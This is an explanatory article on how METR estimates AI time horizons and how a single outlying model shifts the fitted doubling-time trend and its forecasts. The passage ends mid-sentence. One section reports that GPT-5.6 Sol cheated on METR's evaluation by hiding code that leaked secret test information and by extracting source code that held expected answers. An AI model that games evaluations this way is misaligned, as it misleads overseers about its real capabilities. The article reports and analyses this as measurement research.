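# Extrapolating AI time horizons: how far one outlying model moves the fitted trend

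## The time-horizon chart and the question an outlier raises

An AI model's time horizon measures the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a chart of time horizons against release dates. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially. Forecasters fit a line to the series and extend it to estimate when AI systems will manage tasks that take people weeks or months. Occasionally a new model lands well above the line, and forecasters have to decide whether to keep the line, shift it or change its slope.

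According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff and began in 2023, when they left another AI safety nonprofit. Private philanthropies mainly fund it. The big AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models. Investors follow the chart about as closely as researchers do, which is partly why one surprising point on it attracts so much attention.

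### Human time and the time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scorable tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

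METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt most of these tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts or, where METR had no reliable timings (21 tasks in the 2025 paper), an estimate by researchers. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code base, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The time given for a task on METR's chart is therefore closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need.

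AI agents, meaning models equipped with software that lets them use tools, then attempt the same tasks several times each. They succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve of success probability against human time for each model. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For o3, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in their paper, that implies an 80% horizon of between 18 and 28 minutes. But the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same pace, so using the higher success rate lowers the trend line without changing its slope much.

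The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when it put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

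### Doublings and the logarithmic scale

GPT-2, released in 2019, has a time horizon of two seconds. On an ordinary axis running up to many hours, it and most of its successors would sit along the bottom of the chart. A logarithmic axis spreads them out by using equal distances for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. On this axis, a quantity that doubles at a steady pace follows a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

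Suppose the time horizon grows from 60 to 240 minutes in 240 days. It has gone from 60 to 120 and from 120 to 240, which is two doublings, so the doubling time is 120 days. In general the number of doublings is log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon), and the doubling time is the number of days divided by that. The fitted line has the form

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H(0) + t/D,

where H(t) is the horizon on day t and D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models released from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Fits that start in 2023 or 2024 give shorter doubling times.

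A model's distance from the line, its residual, is also easiest to count in doublings. A model one doubling above the line has twice the horizon that the line gives for its release date. It has arrived one doubling time early, which is 120 days in the example.

Equal rises on the chart need not be equal gains in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model crossing the flat stretch could look like an outlier after a fairly ordinary improvement. Frontier models (those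 among the most capable at their release) had passed that stretch by early 2025, so it probably does not explain the surprises of 2026.

### Three task suites and one series

METR has changed its set of tasks as models have improved, and each horizon belongs to a particular task suite:

- TH1 (March 2025) is the original suite of 170 tasks, 14 of which take people eight hours or more.
- TH1.1 (January 2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, and runs on different evaluation software.
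- TH2 (November 2026) adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), staff already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best models could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor on 20 November. The update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

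| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Suite | Relative to the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1 | before |
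| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | TH1.1 | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1 | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | TH1.1 | after |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a human work week | – | TH2 | after |

The first five values come from the table that METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can become. The correction noticeably changed the estimates for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR regards TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The entry for GPT-6 Astra is much weaker evidence than the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,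 2026) took it from a report in The Information, and it is an order of magnitude rather than a measurement that could be used in a fit.

Mixing suites is risky because a model measured on a new suite can appear to jump away from a line fitted on the old one only because the suite changed. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed.

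A doubling time calculated from only the first and last models in the table depends heavily on the last one. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 138 days. Using the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval instead of the central estimate gives a doubling time of 165 days, and using the upper end gives 104 days. Fitting a line through all the models makes the result depend on the whole series, which reduces the last model's influence but does not remove it.

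### When a new model lands above the line

Opus 4.6 made many people ask whether the trend had broken. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon should grow by half a doubling in two months, so if GPT-5.2 was on the trend line, Opus 4.6 was about half a doubling above it. That gap is small compared with the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which spans almost four doublings. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or could be a statistical artifact.

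The distinction matters a lot for forecasts. In the earlier example, the horizon is 240 minutes on day 240 and doubles every 120 days, so the line gives 8 hours for day 360. If a new model arrives that day with a horizon of 32 hours, it is two doublings above the line. A forecaster might then want to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

If the forecaster treats the jump as noise and keeps the old line, the forecast date is 526 days after the new model. If the forecaster treats it as a level shift, a lasting gain after which growth continues at the old rate, the date is 286 days after the new model. The forecaster could also draw a new line through only the last two models, which implies a change of slope, to a doubling time of 40 days, and a date 95 days after the new model. All three dates are compatible with the same observation, and they differ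 only because of how the forecaster interprets the jump.

Other benchmarks can help show whether an outlier reflects faster progress. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, an online discussion of Claude Opus 4.5, one contributor compared METR's figure for the model's 50% time horizon with its results on other benchmarks that should rise along with it. They found that METR's figure was out of line with the others and argued that people were changing their forecasts too much. They did not share the calculation, so readers cannot check the size of the gap. The approach is still sensible, because a jump on only one measure is weaker evidence of faster progress than a jump on all the related measures.

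Someone who says that the line has survived a surprising model may have any of the following in mind:

- The new point falls inside the prediction interval, the range in which the old fit would lead one to expect a new model.
- The slope hardly changes when the forecaster refits the line with the new point included.
- Later models return to the old line.

A model can fall well outside the expected range and barely change the fitted slope. In the 2025 paper, o3 lay above the long-run trend by a margin that Kwa and colleagues judged unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). Yet the doubling time fitted to the whole series, including o3, was about seven months, because the series went back to GPT-2 and one model among a dozen has limited influence on the fit.

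With a short series the opposite can happen. A few scattered models give a wide prediction interval, so a high new point can easily fall inside it. But the newest model is at the end of the series, where a point has the most leverage on the slope, so the refitted line may be considerably steeper. The old line would then have predicted the model, in the loose sense that its interval was wide enough to include it, even though the forecast changed substantially.

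Nobody can know on the day of the release whether later models will return to the line, even if the residual is small and the slope is stable. Suppose the true doubling time drops from 120 days to 90. A model released 90 days later will be only a quarter of a doubling above the old line, which is far too little to notice given the intervals in the table. After a year the gap is a full doubling and still growing. A real acceleration can therefore begin with models that look ordinary. A large outlier, meanwhile, may turn out to be a single lucky measurement, followed by models that fall back to the old line.

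The phrase "the trend holds" describes a level shift poorly, because growth continues at the old rate but later models never return to the old line. Measurement errors can also affect the level of the line more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 120 days, it would shift the date at which the line reaches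 any given horizon by nearly five months, even if the slope were exactly right.

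## How one model's time horizon is estimated, and why the newest is the least certain

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a two-parameter curve to well over a thousand pass-or-fail runs. Most models on the chart failed many of the longer tasks, and those failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. The newest models fail so few tasks that the crossing point depends on a handful of results and on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

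### From runs to a curve

METR first sets the model up as an agent and adjusts the software around it using a small development set of tasks. It then launches independent runs on a larger test set, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. METR's tracker page lists six runs per task, while Alexander Barry's March 2026 study of the method for METR lists eight as typical. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a failure. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task, and the reviewers correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

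For each task, the runs give a success rate S between 0 and 1. METR assumes that the underlying probability of success p falls with the human time t along a logistic curve:

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The parameter h is the human time at which p equals one half, so it is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls off. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

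p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Every doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2^(−β). Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% this is h itself, and at 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6 put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The resulting curve gives the model a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where the curve still gives 37%, so it covers the upper part of the curve well but very little of the lower part.

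The same two parameters determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it solves a fifth of the time, because the additional successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

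METR picks the h and β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed results are under the curve:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)].

The sum runs over all tasks. The weight w is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the same family. A family contains between one and 20 similar tasks, so without the weights, a model that is good at one kind of puzzle would get credit for it up to 20 times. With the weights, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that stand alone. Barry found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

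METR estimates each model's time horizon separately, without using its release date. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian point out that the exponential growth on the chart is therefore an empirical finding, not a result of how the individual points are estimated.

### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on randomly redrawn data. It draws from the roughly 80 task families with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others are left out. It then redraws the tasks within each family, and the attempts within each task, in the same way. For each redrawn dataset, it recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons. According to Kwa's note for METR, the full analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits, most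 of them for the intervals.

The interval shows roughly how much the estimate could have changed if METR had built a different suite from the same kinds of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the TH1 suite, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, but Kwa still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

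Running each task more times would not make the estimate much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent and followed a logistic curve, about 60% of model-task pairs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. When a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a task, the eighth run adds very little information beyond the first. The precision of the estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of distinct tasks, especially those near the model's horizon.

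The evaluation software also affects the estimate slightly. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores on the two systems, and both did better on Vivaria. These shifts are small compared with the bootstrap intervals, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase of about a third is equivalent to about 0.4 of a doubling.

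### Running out of hard tasks

Lee explains that to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and the horizon lies between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on the estimate.

The effect is clear when the limits of METR's intervals are divided by the central estimate. All the figures below are for TH1.1, and those up to Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction. For Mythos Preview, the table uses 16 hours, although METR reported "at least 16 hours".

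| Model | Central estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The lower limit stays at about half the central estimate for every model, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to constrain it. The upper limit depends on a few long tasks. If a bootstrap draw leaves out the task families in which Opus 4.6 fails, hardly any failures remain to pull the curve down, and it crosses 50% beyond the longest task. The model's upper limit is 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

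Mythos Preview's time horizon has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder. The interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's in relative terms, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy.

 The bootstrap takes the logistic shape for granted, including the stretch where five tasks are all there is to test it.

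Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR reported in January 2026 that the move to TH1.1 lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within a month, METR's chart also included Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was again several times the central estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the missing tasks can matter. It used a different suite, made up of existing benchmarks, and found a horizon of 150 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on the questions with single-token answers. It then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with human times between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate dropped to about 19 minutes, three doublings lower, without any new answers from Astra. Because those failures were assumed, 19 minutes is no firmer an estimate than 150, but a suite without hard tasks can't rule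 out either.

Real results can have a similar effect when only a few tasks decide the estimate. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, the blogger shash42 noted that only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two more successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning tasks, which AI companies have their own reasons to train for, so a jump on the chart could come from progress on a fairly narrow kind of work.

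### Uncertain human times

Another weakness of the long tasks is that METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of the tasks lack a usable measurement, by Nguyen and Fithian's count.

Barry's study for METR worked out how large the errors are in both the measured human times and the researchers' estimates. For the measured times, he compared several people's successful attempts at the same task and found that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the true human time. For the estimates, he looked at tasks the researchers had estimated before anyone attempted them, and about 80% of those estimates fell within a factor of four.

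With errors of this size, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose times METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky. A model that solves a task recorded as 20 hours may have solved one that really takes 10. Barry expects this to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to lower the 80% horizons of models in general. The published intervals leave this error out because the bootstrap treats the human times as exact.

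The estimates also depend on how METR calculates human task times. According to Kwa's note for METR, using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer on average. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Counting a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the times further. Choices like these mostly raise or lower all the models' time horizons together, so they matter less for deciding whether one model is an outlier.

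### How far the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves

Barry's study for METR also recalculated the horizons under other assumptions. Opus 4.6 had the highest 50% horizon at the time, and its estimate changed the most. The table's value for a shared slope is calculated from the percentage change Barry reported, and the other values come directly from him or METR.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
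|---|---|
| METR's fit before the correction | about 14.5 hours |
| METR's fit after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes removed | about 9 hours |
| Same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The correction in the first two rows concerns a penalty on steep curves. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², which made every curve a little too shallow. In log-odds the curve is a straight line, and flattening it amounts to rotating it around the middle of the data. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the 50% point, so a flatter line reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the 50% point, so a flatter line reaches 50% at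 a shorter task length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent strong models by up to 20%.

Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by −log(1 − p), which is 3.9 if the curve gave the model a 98% chance of success and 6.9 if it gave a 99.9% chance. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make a steep curve fit much worse, and the best fit becomes shallower. Barry changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a measure of ability should not fall when the results improve. Of all the models tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop.

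Barry then tried other curves. Some allow for occasional failures even on the easiest tasks, for instance by capping the probability of success at 99.5%. Others are fitted by minimising squared errors, which makes them less sensitive to surprising failures, and still others assume no particular shape. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. He compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the others. The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, although several others came close. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 30% below METR's published figure.

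METR has published about 15% of its tasks. Using only the private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. The drop is almost entirely due to RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning optimisation tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had never completed. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so the gain is probably real, but it concerns one type of work.

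Noise in the human times is the hardest error to correct, since nobody knows the true times. Barry added more noise to the data, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The extrapolation is uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Capping all human times at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

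Barry concluded that reasonable choices mostly leave the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. Every estimate in the table is inside the interval, though the last is close to the lower limit. But the interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which is easy to stay inside, and nearly all the changes lower the estimate. Twelve hours is probably too high as a central estimate for Opus 4.6, even if the interval contains the true value.

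Whether Opus 4.6 is an outlier depends more on which results are counted than on the width of the interval. If GPT-5.2 was on the trend line, Opus 4.6 was about half a doubling above it. Removing the failures on easy tasks lowers Opus 4.6's estimate by 0.4 of a doubling, and leaving out the public tasks lowers it by 0.7. Neither change affects most other models much, so either could account for most or all of the apparent jump.

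### When the score depends on cheating

How individual runs are scored can matter even more than the curve. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

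METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. These two estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart.

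None of the three treatments measures what the model can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the estimated horizon too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about the horizon.

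Of the three estimates, 11.3 hours is the most sensible for comparison because the standard rule treats all models alike. But that rule works well only as long as cheating is rare and METR catches it. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also influence how often a model cheats. A successor with the same abilities could therefore get a much longer estimated time horizon than GPT-5.6 Sol just because it cheats less.

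METR did not consider any of the values a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable for a safety assessment, but it cannot be used to test the trend because it relies on the assumption that the trend continued.

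### Equal ratios and unequal gains

Even a perfectly measured horizon leaves open how much better one model is than another. Nguyen and Fithian address this in their October 2026 reanalysis by changing one part of METR's formula. In their simpler version, the log-odds of success are

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of the AI, β is the same for all AIs and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which may bend but never slopes downwards. They estimate a single f from the results of all the AIs together.

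Their fuller version gives each task a difficulty made up of the value of f at the task's human time, a random deviation shared by the task's family, and a random deviation specific to the task. The statistical model also allows an AI's repeated runs on the same task to have similar results, which fits the high share of cases where the runs all succeed or all fail.

For the comparison, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three ways, which makes 12 comparisons. Their baseline was the shared-slope logistic curve that had done best in Barry's study. It beat METR's standard fit on 11 of the 12, and both new versions beat the baseline on all 12.

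The improvement comes largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis is good evidence about the shape of f, but it does little to settle the horizon of Opus 4.6.

Equal ratios of time horizon need not be equal gains in ability, because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In the simpler version, an AI's 50% horizon H satisfies α = β f(log₂ H), so a small rise in α increases H much more where f is flat than where it is steep.

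This affects METR's published horizons less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α from their fuller version, rescaled to fit METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's own (R² = 0.996). This is probably because METR fits its straight line to an AI's results at every task length, so a local flat stretch has little influence on the line. Equal distances on METR's chart may therefore represent nearly equal gains in α, but the time labels on the axis would then be partly wrong. A model plotted at ten minutes would have roughly the ability its position suggests, but the tasks on which it succeeds half the time may be considerably shorter or longer than ten minutes.

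This agreement holds only for the tasks METR has used so far, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. If tasks of one to four weeks are about equally hard for AIs, a model that can do the first of them will soon be able to do the rest, and its horizon will rise sharply after an ordinary improvement.

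## How much a single model can move the fitted doubling time

When a fit contains only four or five models, adding the newest can change the doubling time by weeks, and the uncertainty about that model's horizon can change it by months. The same model would hardly matter in a fit with twenty. Both results follow from the formula for the fitted line. Most standard statistical remedies for outliers are of limited use here because they need more models than a short series contains.

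### The least-squares line

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, describes the two steps METR uses to estimate the trend. METR first fits a success curve to each model's results and reads off the model's horizon. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares. On the TH1.1 data, this gives a doubling time of about four months. The second step uses only the central estimates, so a model whose horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours counts as much as one whose horizon METR has estimated to within a factor of two.

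Let x be a model's release date in days and y = log₂(horizon). Least squares chooses the line y = a + bx that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)².

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models in the fit, and Sxx measures how widely the release dates are spread. The slope b is in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days.

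A model's influence on the slope of the fitted line depends on its release date. If its horizon is one doubling higher than METR estimated, the slope changes by (x − x̄)/Sxx, where x is the model's release date, x̄ is the average release date, and Sxx is the sum of squared deviations from that average. Even a large error in the horizon of a model released near the average date barely changes the slope, though it still raises or lowers the line. An error of the same size changes the slope most when the model is among the earliest or latest released.

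A decrease in the slope also changes the doubling time more than an equal increase does, because the doubling time is the inverse of the slope. Starting from a doubling time of 120 days, a 30% increase in the slope shortens it by 28 days, while a 30% decrease lengthens it by 51 days.

### What one added model does

Suppose a forecaster has already fitted a line to n models and a new one arrives. Let e be its residual from the old line in doublings, and d the number of days between its release and the old average date. Refitting the line changes the slope by

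e·d·k / (Sxx + k·d²), where k = n/(n + 1)

and Sxx still refers to the old models. The change is proportional to e, so a model exactly on the old line leaves the slope as it was.

Because the distance d is in both the numerator and the denominator, the effect of a given residual on the slope increases with d up to d = √(Sxx/k), then decreases. It decreases because the line needs only a slight tilt to get close to a model released much later than the others. A real acceleration still shows up more clearly with time, because the residual itself keeps growing.

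Statisticians measure a point's leverage by how far the line moves when the point moves. In a fit to N models, it is

leverage = 1/N + (x − x̄)²/Sxx,

with the averages and Sxx now including the new model. A leverage of 0.6 means that if the model's horizon rises by one doubling, the line at its release date rises by 0.6 of a doubling. The leverages always add up to 2, because the line has two parameters, so with five models the average is 0.4.

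The oldest model in a series can have nearly as much leverage on the fitted trend as the newest, but METR can usually bracket an old model's horizon well between tasks it passes and tasks it fails. The newest model's horizon is the least certain because it fails so few of the suite's tasks.

If the models are evenly spaced, s days apart, the formula becomes simpler. The newest of N models changes the slope by

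6e / (s·N·(N + 1)).

The effect therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the number of models. Suppose the doubling time is 120 days, a new model arrives every 90 days, and the latest model's time horizon is twice what the trend predicts. Refitting the trend with that model included gives a doubling time of 95 days if it is the fifth in the series, 101 if it is the sixth, 112 if it is the tenth, and 118 if it is the twentieth.

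The early estimates of faster growth relied on too few data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January 2026 update, METR's original report suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. The post called that estimate pretty speculative, which is fair, since one lucky measurement at the end of such a short series could account for a good part of the change.

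The update also showed that the fit is more stable over a longer series. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose and the estimates for GPT-4 fell. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Part of that stability came from using the same values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits, because METR had not rerun those models. The oldest of them are years older than the rest of the series, so they have a lot of leverage. Fitting one trend to such a long series also assumes that the growth rate was constant over the whole period, which makes the choice of start date important.

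### A worked example with five models

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate by METR. It starts from the time horizons of four models in METR's January 2026 table: Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, o3 at 121, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. The last three were released 51, 164 and 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The average date is day 122 and Sxx is 44,490. The slope is 0.00831 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 120 days. Extended to day 346, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the line gives a horizon of 543 minutes, or about nine hours.

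METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, which is 0.41 of a doubling above the line. With e = 0.41, d = 224 and k = 0.8, the formula adds 0.00086 to the slope, and the doubling time falls from 120 to 109 days. Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.58 in the new fit. Its date also gives it nearly the largest possible effect on the slope for its value of e, since the effect in this example is greatest at d = 236.

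The table repeats the calculation with Opus 4.6 at each end of its confidence interval. The last column gives the date when each trend line reaches 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Residual from the four-model line, in doublings | Doubling time after refitting | Line reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | – | 120 days | June 2027 |
| 5 hours | −0.86 | 154 days | January 2028 |
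| 719 minutes | +0.41 | 109 days | April 2027 |
| 66 hours | +2.87 | 70 days | August 2026 |

Adding the central estimate brings the forecast forward by about ten weeks. The uncertainty in that estimate has a much larger effect, because the forecast dates from the two ends of its interval are almost 18 months apart. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement behind the latest results is "extremely noisy."

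Opus 4.6 shortens the fitted doubling time only if its horizon is above 543 minutes. Its horizon is 431 minutes on METR's private tasks alone, and leaving out the public tasks changes most other models' horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. If Opus 4.6 is set to 431 minutes and the other four models are unchanged, the doubling time is 131 days. So whether Opus 4.6 is evidence of faster or slower growth in this small series depends on whether the fit includes the 15% of tasks that METR has published.

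The example also mixes values from before and after METR's correction of 3 March 2026. The four older estimates predate it and the 719 minutes do not. The correction lowered recent models by up to 20% and, as METR (2026) reported in March, affected earlier ones less. Two consistent versions of the series show how much the mixture could matter:

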